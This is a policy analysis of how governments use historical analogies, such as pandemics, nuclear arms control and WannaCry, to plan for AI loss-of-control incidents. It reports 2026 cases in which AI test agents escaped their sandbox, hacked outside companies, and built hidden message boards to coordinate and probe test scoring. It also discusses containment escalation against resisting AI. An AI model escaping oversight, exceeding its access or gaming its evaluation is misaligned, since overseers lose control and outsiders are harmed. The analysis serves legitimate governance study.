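Surveillance is the weakest of these remedies. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, note that detection relies on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking, and that a model may behave differently when tested. They want governments to agree on what counts as a loss of control and to track computing resources. Chatham House suggests that outsiders could also watch how AI systems behave in public, much as financial regulators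 watch markets before they inspect a bank's books, but this would miss anything that happens inside a company.

Notification has advanced furthest. The table sets the deadlines that Zhang and colleagues list for AI beside those in the health regulations.

| Rule | Who must report, and to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| International Health Regulations | Governments to WHO | 24 hours, after up to 48 hours of assessment |
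| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | AI companies to regulators | Two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| California's SB 53 | Large AI developers to the authorities | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large AI developers to the state | 72 hours for a safety incident |

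Under the European code, reporting is also not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to report. But none of the three AI rules requires the authority that receives a report to warn other countries, whereas the Chernobyl conventions require such warnings for reactor accidents.

The next step, declaring an emergency, has no counterpart for AI. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, asks who would decide that an AI incident had become an international emergency, and there is no obvious answer. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold in the industry's safety frameworks either. China's guidelines define four levels of severity, but for domestic use. Chatham House proposes agreeing on "red lines" in advance, so that crossing one automatically activates emergency powers or a duty to share information.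 Russell Alexander wanted a similar trigger in 1976, before anyone received the swine flu vaccine.

Chatham House also recommends keeping draft agreements ready. American diplomats drafted limits on a group of greenhouse gases years before governments were willing to adopt them in the Kigali Amendment of 2016. WHO's members started work on the Pandemic Agreement only after COVID-19 had struck, and much of the urgency had gone by the time they adopted it.

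*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) gives the fullest plan for containment. It separates accidents from incidents in which an AI system deliberately resists human control. In an accident, for example, many AI agents might compete for electricity or money faster than people could intervene. The remedy is a circuit breaker, an automatic switch that engineers install beforehand. It stops the harm by cutting the links between the agents, much as stock market circuit breakers halt trading during a crash.

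Gruetzemacher wants officials to escalate deliberately against an AI system that resists. They would start by isolating it, then shut down networks and data centres, and at the extreme cut off power and industrial production. They would accept catastrophic damage at that last stage only to prevent something worse, such as human extinction. They would also have to remove the threat before restoring anything, because the system might have hidden dormant copies on other devices or might persuade people to help it. He therefore emphasizes resilience, such as backup power and food supplies, partly because officials are more likely to order a shutdown if they know people can survive it.

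The closest computing parallel to an outbreak, for judging countermeasures, is WannaCry, a malicious program that encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, and Chatham House puts the cost to Britain's National Health Service at £92 million. Private security firms led the response, and an independent researcher stopped the spread the same evening by registering an internet address. A fix for the flaw that WannaCry exploited had been available for two months, so the harm occurred because users had not installed it. WannaCry spread like a disease, but people created it, and Western governments later blamed hackers linked to North Korea.

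Sample sharing would be harder to apply to AI. Investigators would want records of what an AI system did and preferably a copy of the system. A leading model may be its owner's most valuable asset, whereas a virus sample has little value to the government that hands it over. The negotiators in Geneva have not settled what a country should receive for sharing its pathogens, and a company would have even more reason to ask what it was getting in return.

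### What participants reached for in invented emergencies

In June 2024 the American cybersecurity agency CISA held a four-hour exercise with more than 50 people from governments and companies, including OpenAI, Nvidia and Microsoft (Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024)). Participants practised passing information between companies and officials, but CISA did not say what the simulated incident was. RAND has published more about its own exercises.

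*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario that RAND ran four times in 2025 with different players. In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 people played the president's senior security advisers. They first heard that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was responsible. The scenario then jumped ahead a week, and they learned that AI agents acting on their own had carried out the attack, had spread worldwide and were taking control of factories. Current or former officials filled 17 of the 50 seats across the four runs, including every seat in the fourth. The other players were mostly RAND analysts.

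Every group wanted to know who was responsible. If it was China, the players saw an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help in locking down networks immediately. They could not do both, so they looked for measures that would be right in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. Many of their other requests would be familiar to a health official, including rapid analysis of the AI, targeted shutdowns and advice for the public. But they also asked for rules of engagement, ways to deter other states from exploiting the crisis, and means of counterattack, up to electromagnetic pulse weapons.

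The exercise cannot show that officials would naturally think of war rather than disease, because RAND described the event as an attack and staged the exercise as a meeting of security advisers. It does show that the pandemic remedies depend heavily on the assumption that there is no enemy. Players who were unsure of the cause could not contain the threat first and assign blame later, because containing a rogue AI required the cooperation of their chief suspect.

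Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, ran a different scenario with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Groups of fifteen to twenty played a cabinet whose government had funded a national AI model that criminals were now using for large-scale cyberattacks. The players spent time debating whether this was a national crisis or a routine problem, because nobody had agreed on a threshold. They had to rely on the developer's account of the risks, and acting against the developer meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong product. They found international negotiations too slow to help. In the second half, a rival company published an equally capable model with few safeguards, and the government lost the leverage it had over a single developer.

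*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026) describes a series of ten exercises, RAND's largest, in which 119 officials, analysts and other experts faced a pandemic caused by the accidental release of a virus that AI had helped to design. They ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as the most important need. Pandemic response is the literal remedy for this kind of AI emergency, so the usual doubts about the analogy do not arise.

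### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Computer programs can copy themselves, and each copy can make more, so acting early is valuable. If infections double every three days, a government that acts a week sooner faces about a fifth as many. If copies of a program double every hour, responders who act six hours sooner face one sixty-fourth as many. Epidemics illustrate this better than any other precedent for AI. But the deadlines in the health regulations suit diseases that spread over days and weeks. WannaCry had reached 100 countries before a 24-hour deadline would have expired, so for fast incidents Gruetzemacher's automatic switches would be more useful than faster notification.

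The pandemic analogy leaves out the AI system's owner. Nobody makes an ordinary epidemic, so health officials have no one to order to stop it. An AI system usually runs on computers that belong to someone, and the company that built it may be able to switch it off. Officials who thought only of outbreaks might start protecting possible victims before they called the developer. The analogy fits better once anyone can download the model, because officials then have no single owner to call, as the European players discovered.

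Governments usually hide outbreaks out of embarrassment or fear for their trade, but they may also want to protect a military advantage over rivals when they hide an AI accident. The COVID-19 negotiations suggest that even governments with a common interest in stopping a disease find it hard to share what they know.

Viruses adapt to containment, and new variants of the COVID-19 virus partly escaped people's acquired immunity. But variants arise by chance, whereas a capable AI system might work out what responders would do next and prepare for it. Officials can publish a quarantine plan without helping the virus, but they would have to keep parts of an AI containment plan secret, which conflicts with the openness that international health cooperation depends on.

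The analogy also encourages waiting. Gruetzemacher recommends resilience partly because it is politically easier than pausing AI development, yet he accepts that in some scenarios regaining control would be impossible. He has no response plan for those, only defences that governments must build beforehand. Zhang and colleagues compare the choice to one between fire escapes and fire-resistant buildings, and they prefer the buildings. They want Chinese regulators to require developers to test for dangerous capabilities and to commit in advance to safeguards at set thresholds. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 framework includes "red lines" beyond which a developer might have to restrict further development. These ideas fit the prevention phase of China's emergency system, but they draw more on product regulation than on epidemic control.

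Public health has a precedent for halting dangerous work before an outbreak, though it seldom comes up in discussions of AI. In October 2014 the American government stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017 after adopting a procedure for reviewing such research. The pause affected a small number of projects that depended on public money. AI companies raise most of their own money, so a government would need a law or an agreement to stop their work.

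## What part did analogies play in the response to the AI incidents of 2026?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Between 11 and 13 July some escaped the test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

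In August METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorised. OpenAI had supposedly isolated the agents from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked. According to Berlinski's *The Thought*, OpenAI had already found and destroyed one such board, and the agents had built another within two days.

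On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests since April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* attributes the models' internet access to a configuration error. In September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. A government review found that the agent had not reached sensitive personal data. All these incidents happened during testing, and the known damage was small, but the United Nations' scientific panel on AI called the Hugging Face attack "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of how people could lose control of AI.

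### Who cited which precedent

Many commentators had chosen a precedent before the attack. On 3 June Ferguson called for the kind of strategic doctrine and arms control that had steadied the Cold War. He wished that someone like Henry Kissinger, who published *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* in 1957, would write a book called *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*. In his own working paper of that title, dated 2 June, Ferguson (2026) saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement. A week later The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026) proposed a technological disarmament pact between the United States and China, but said that any attempt at regulation would probably fail.

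Later that month Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued in the online magazine Persuasion for an international ban on superintelligence. He wanted "trust but verify" checks like those in the nuclear agreements, and thought them feasible because satellites can observe the construction of large data centres and one Taiwanese company makes nearly all the most advanced chips. These proposals predate the attack, so it cannot have inspired them, but it gave people who already compared AI with the bomb a new example.

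People who compared AI with a pandemic mostly did so as a warning. Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică*, a Romanian version of a *New York Times* article, recalls that the entrepreneur Matt Shumer opened a widely shared warning about AI earlier in the year by asking readers to think of February 2020, when most people outside China had not yet noticed what was coming. His comparison was about noticing too late, and a government could not have taken a policy from it.

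Several writers looked to history after the summer's incidents. In *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, published in August, Garton Ash (2026) called Hiroshima the most obvious analogy but argued that it was too hopeful. A few governments controlled the first nuclear weapons, whereas he likened AI development to ten Manhattan Projects run by competing companies. Even with so few governments involved, the Cuban missile crisis nearly led to war, and it took a quarter of a century after Hiroshima to get a working Non-Proliferation Treaty. He also expected the first AI disaster to hurt some countries much more than others, which would make cooperation harder. He used nuclear history to predict that governments would respond slowly, and he did not recommend a nuclear-style remedy.

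*Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, an Oman Observer essay by a writer who had worked in counterterrorism and cyberdefence, compared the incidents with the missed warnings before September 2001. The American commission on those attacks blamed a "failure of imagination", and the essay applied the phrase to AI. The lesson is that officials should put the signs together sooner. That doesn't require the surveillance and military powers that Congress granted after the attacks, although officials who remember 2001 may think of those as well.

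In The Free Press in August, Ferguson imagined the AI boom ending either in the kind of financial crisis that usually follows an investment mania or in a model going out of control. At best the model would empty the accounts of a medium-sized bank, and at worst it would help to start a third world war. The bank is the victim in this scenario, whereas people who want to supervise AI companies as regulators supervise banks are comparing the AI company itself to a bank.

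Politicians mostly preferred nuclear comparisons. On 16 September Ivonne A-Baki, a diplomat from Ecuador and Lebanon whom Tonga had nominated for UN secretary-general, called for governments to regulate AI like nuclear weapons (AFP, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). According to Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), a Lithuanian report of the interview, she said the world was close to a third world war in which AI would be a danger alongside nuclear weapons, and that the United States and China had to agree on the technology's future. She used the nuclear comparison to define the problem and convey how much was at stake, but the interview does not mention a limit, an inspectorate or a way to check compliance.

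Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, made much more specific proposals. Before President Trump met President Xi in September, he asked for an agreement that included checks on data centres, as CBS News reported in *Rep. Ro Khanna says "international agreement" on AI is needed with China*. After the summit he called for an enforceable treaty to ban AI that can improve itself without human training and to monitor the leading laboratories, according to IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*. He also supported a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause some advanced development.

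Khanna linked the treaty to the July attack. He wrote to the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI to ask whether they were ready for an incident like the one at Hugging Face. VirasoroVirtual's *Ro Khanna pide un tratado entre EE.UU. y China* (2026), citing The Verge, reports that he also asked whether they had off switches and would accept inspections by a non-governmental agency. In a letter to the director of national intelligence, quoted in Financiarul's *DeepSeek, Alibaba și Moonshot AI primesc cereri privind siguranța sistemelor*, he argued that neither country gains if humanity loses control of its own fate. He was assuming a shared fear, which Cold War arms control also depended on. Khanna admitted that a treaty was unlikely soon and suggested starting with a working group of American and Chinese experts.

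A column reposted by the Rim Country Gazette says that Khanna explicitly modelled his treaty on the nuclear deals. It raises the usual objections to the analogy, that missiles could not launch themselves and that terrorists could not easily build one. But its main complaint is that the analogy treats the nuclear danger as a problem already solved, when Russia has threatened to use smaller nuclear weapons in Ukraine. The column also dates the Cuban missile crisis to 1963 instead of 1962, and the Able Archer military exercise to five years after that instead of 1983. These mistakes hardly affect its argument.

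Sam Altman had asked for an AI equivalent of the IAEA at the New Delhi summit, months before his company's agents attacked Hugging Face. On 23 July, a week after Hugging Face's disclosure, the IAEA's director-general, Rafael Grossi, rejected the idea in a debate among candidates for UN secretary-general. According to Legit.ng's *UN Secretary-General Race*, he said that "the diffuse way in which models are developed" made such an agency difficult, and proposed a platform where governments and others could agree on rules of behaviour. Grossi knows well what inspectors need, but he also had a reason not to promise inspections of American and Chinese companies, because either country could veto his candidacy. In October Vadim Kozyulin, who works at the Russian foreign ministry's diplomatic academy, told the news site Lenta.ru that verifying a comprehensive ban on AI was practically impossible.

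Company heads relied less on nuclear history in September, and two of them made proposals that do not depend on a nuclear precedent. Dario Amodei, who has compared himself to Leo Szilard, proposed giving outside evaluators the same access as employees and coordinating a slowdown among companies and governments. Altman told the Security Council that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone.

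António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, used several precedents within about two months. According to the Russian site Realnoe Vremya, he told the General Assembly in September that the existential risk from AI was like that from nuclear weapons, and warned that unregulated rivalry could lead to confrontation as it had in Europe before 1914. On 24 November he told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held their makers to account (quoted in Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Each comparison supported a particular point, and a different one might have done as well. Because he drew on so many past events, he was probably not taking his policy from any one of them.

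President Trump, who had more power over the response than anyone else, did not rely on a historical analogy. In mid-September he called the threat that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX", according to Boston 25 News' *UN chief urges global AI cooperation*.

### What governments adopted

The table lists the main measures of 2026, each beside the analogy that would recommend something similar. The last column gives the origin that the public evidence best supports for each measure.

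| Date | Measure | Analogy with a similar remedy | Likeliest origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump's executive order asks some companies to let officials review powerful models 30 days before release | Drug licensing, but voluntary | Bargaining over an earlier, stronger draft |
| June | Washington orders Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two models | Control of nuclear exports | Existing export control powers |
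| 21 September | 22 leaders sign the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | The IAEA and drug licensing | Partly analogy, partly bargaining |
| 25 September | The United States and China announce an incident channel and a dialogue | The direct line of 1963 | Bargaining at a summit |
| 29 September | Trump and six technology companies sign the White House accord | Company audits and bank supervision | Bargaining with the companies |
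| November | At the Bridgetown summit, the UN calls for a framework to manage AI risks | The IAEA, in its independent oversight | Existing UN bodies and bargaining |

The best tests of whether analogies caused the government's decisions require records that are not yet available. Nobody outside the White House can compare what officials said about nuclear history in private with what they said in public, or find the moment when a precedent changed someone's mind. Weaker tests are possible now. An analogy cannot have caused a measure that came before anyone in government used the analogy. It should also explain, better than rival explanations do, why officials chose that measure and rejected others.

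The June order came before the July attack, so it could not have been a response to it. Officials were worried about a reported way to bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Persuasion says the administration used export controls. American export law already treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days.

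Someone who reasoned from nuclear weapons would have restricted Americans too, since private Americans cannot freely own plutonium. A model without working safeguards is also as dangerous in American hands as in foreign ones. The order covered only foreigners because the available legal power applied only to them. The law therefore defined the problem and supplied the remedy, as an analogy can. According to Biometric Update, it remained unclear what evidence the restriction was based on and how anyone could review it.

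Of the measures taken, the US–China channel best matches a nuclear precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their direct line a few months after the Cuban missile crisis, and the United States and China announced the AI channel a few months after the Hugging Face attack. But bargaining could also explain the timing. The summit dealt with trade as well as AI, and both governments could accept a channel because it imposed no limits. On the morning of the meeting, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly" where it was, and that China agreed. The two sides also used different names for the talks. Axios reported a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese statement of 26 September called it an AI dialogue.

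An analogy with arms control could have justified either Khanna's treaty or a telephone line, so it cannot explain why the leaders went no further than the line. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, doubted that Beijing would keep its side of a treaty. Trump's own statement explains the outcome more simply. American and Chinese officials had also met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, so those arranging the new talks could have used that precedent without thinking about Kennedy and Khrushchev.

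In the voluntary White House accord, companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). These measures resemble the rules that Congress imposed on listed companies in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed amid accounting fraud. Nobody is known to have mentioned Enron. Lawyers for large companies use such measures routinely and need not have the scandal in mind. A past crisis can therefore shape the response to a new one through standard procedure, without anyone drawing an analogy.

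Khanna called the White House's planned meeting with the companies a marketing exercise, and asked why the public should let firms that want to maximise profits decide what is safe. In *Ro Khanna Says You Can't Trust Tech Billionaires*, Bolt (2026) replied that the accord does not ask people to trust the firms. That claim depends on whether the auditor can publish an unwelcome finding and what happens after it does. The accord is not legally enforceable, whereas the rules of 2002 carried prison sentences.

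Analogies had the most influence on international proposals. On 21 September the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Call for Control. Leaders including those of Canada, Germany, Australia and the European Commission signed it, but the United States and China did not. The signatories asked developers for compulsory testing before release and governments for shared reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses a capability threshold.

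Five days later Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. His model for writing technical standards was the International Telecommunication Union, and his model for verification was the IAEA. This is more careful than the slogan "an IAEA for AI" because it gives each precedent a specific role. But Balakrishnan also said that countries do not trust one another, and he wanted to begin with comparable testing methods and cross-border incident reports, neither of which requires inspectors. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration asking the General Assembly to start negotiations.

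In 2023 Guterres wanted an AI equivalent of the IAEA. At the Bridgetown summit in Barbados in November 2026, he instead asked governments for a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", according to dpa-AFX. He gave them a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). The Greek site Myportal reported that he wanted independent and credible oversight, but he did not say who would carry it out. The framework's name resembles that of a voluntary guide that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023. He may have asked for a framework because governments that would refuse foreign inspectors could support one.

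The United Nations also had bodies ready to use. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, where the scientific panel released its preliminary report. Four days later the agents began their attack. The General Assembly planned an informal meeting on AI for 15 December to build support for the next Dialogue in May 2027. The UN calendar shaped these dates more than any precedent did.

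In a message to the Bridgetown summit, President Emmanuel Macron of France said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call for AI Security, and that companies should have to accept its principles to gain access to markets. The threat of being denied market access is a stronger incentive than a historical lesson, and a government with a large market can use it whether or not anyone thinks AI is like a bomb.

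By early December Khanna was also asking Congress to regulate and tax AI to protect jobs, according to IANS's *Ro Khanna says US Congress must regulate, tax AI to protect jobs* (2026). He made the request at a shadow hearing, an unofficial session that members of the minority party can hold. The hearing was about risks from AI and cyberattacks in the rivalry between the United States and China, the subject of his treaty.

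None of the measures in the table includes a numerical limit, a licence or an inspection. Khanna, A-Baki and Balakrishnan used the nuclear analogies most directly, but none of them controlled the government of a country with leading AI companies. Edward Kennedy and Arthur Schlesinger similarly compared the invasion of Iraq with Pearl Harbor in 2003 but could not stop it. Nuclear history may still have had an indirect effect by making verification a normal subject for foreign ministers, but that would be hard to prove because many AI researchers had been asking for verification long before the attack.

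### What the checks would have shown in the first week

Neustadt and May's checks work best before officials have a policy to defend, in this case during the week from 16 to 23 July. Anyone who applies them now has to leave out what METR and others found in August. OpenAI's discovery on 20 July changed the problem halfway through that week, so officials would have needed to write the first list twice. The list entries are illustrations.

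| | 16 July | 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Someone broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI's agents probably did it, during a test |
| Unclear | Who did it, and why | What the agents were trying to do, and whether they reached anyone else |
| Presumed | A person or a government was directing the attack | OpenAI has stopped the agents, and other companies' tests are secure |

The presumption about other companies was false. Anthropic's models had been breaking into outside systems since April, although Anthropic did not disclose this until 30 July. If officials had written the presumption down, they could have asked every leading company to search its records that week. This would have taken a few telephone calls. Carter's staff could likewise have made a few calls in 1979 to ask when Soviet troops had arrived in Cuba.

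It was also unclear whether there were more victims. When a journalist asked Altman in late July whether OpenAI's agents might have hacked other systems, he answered, "I mean there could be, yeah." According to Berlinski, OpenAI had by then admitted that the agents had used exposed passwords and similar credentials to get into four accounts on four services. An official who concluded only that OpenAI had contained the incident would have missed that the company was unsure how far the agents had gone.

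Only after this list would staff compare the attack with past events.

| Analogy | Likenesses | Differences | First week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control | A dangerous technology, two leading countries, and an accident that a rival could misread | No government ordered the attack, and both companies are based in the United States | Tell Beijing what happened and that Washington did not direct it, and ask whether Chinese laboratories have had similar failures |
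| The IAEA | A useful technology, known operators, and a failure of containment | Nobody diverted anything, nothing is missing from an account, and no agency has inspectors to send | Ask every company to declare similar tests, and send government experts to examine OpenAI's |
| Pandemic response | The victim noticed first, other victims are possible, and the harm can spread fast | The agents have an owner who can switch them off, and they can coordinate | Trace every system the agents reached, warn its owner, and notify other countries |

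The arms-control analogy would have helped least in July. Its main remedy is a limit agreed between rivals, which takes years to negotiate, and governments had no dispute to settle on 20 July. A message to Beijing was still worth sending, because agents that had broken into one outside company might also have reached a Chinese one. American diplomats could have sent it through their embassy, as governments did before they had direct lines.

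Officials following the IAEA analogy would have asked companies to declare whether they ran hacking tests and what precautions they took, which could have exposed Anthropic's breaches sooner. Proposals since then have mostly concerned the release of models. In November Federico Fusco, a legal scholar at Alfaisal University, suggested that developers confidentially notify a regulator when a model combines serious hacking skill with foreseeable exposure to the public, according to Biometric Update. A duty that begins at release would have come too late in July, when nobody outside OpenAI was using the agents.

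The pandemic analogy gives the most detailed instructions, because the health regulations allow 48 hours to assess an event and 24 more to report it. The July attack was unexpected, and it could have spread abroad, since developers in many countries use Hugging Face. Those are two of the regulations' four tests, and meeting two is enough to require a report. If officials had followed this timetable from 20 July, they would have warned other governments by 23 July. Tracing the agents' contacts would also have been the most direct way to find the other accounts.

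But the health regulations offer no guidance on how to deal with OpenAI, which could shut the agents down and also held the evidence. Air-accident investigation is a better model here, because investigators secure the wreckage before anyone repairs it. OpenAI and METR both published reports on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI recognised the agents as its own. That was respectably fast, given that international rules ask for a preliminary report on an air crash within 30 days. However, METR had no legal right to the evidence, as air-accident investigators do.

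A combined plan for the first week would therefore have had officials call OpenAI, make it preserve its records, trace the agents' contacts, question the other companies and warn other governments. Staff could have done most of this without a new institution, though companies might have refused to answer. The plan did not have to settle whether the world needed a treaty.

Alexander's question would have helped officials prepare for what came next. In July, they could have agreed to treat the problem as industry-wide and make reporting compulsory if a second company reported a similar breach, as Anthropic did on 30 July. They could also have agreed that Washington would set up a formal system of international warnings if agents reached a foreign government's computers. The Australian case met that condition in September. That month the United States did set up a channel for AI incidents, with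 China. Cold War precedent suggests a line to the main rival, but the foreign government that needed a warning was that of Australia, an ally.
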